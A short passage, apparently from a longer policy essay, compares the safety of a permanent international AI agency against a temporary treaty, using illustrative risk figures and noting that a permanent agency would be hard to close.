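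The permanent agency would be much safer if the true figure were 10%, and the temporary treaty would be safer if it were 0.1%. This calculation treats the two disasters as equally bad and assumes that nobody captures the temporary treaty, so the break-even figure is only illustrative. Governments could learn more about the danger by testing new models, and lengthen the treaty's term if the results were alarming. Starting with the permanent agency would make changing course much harder, because five members could block any attempt to close it.
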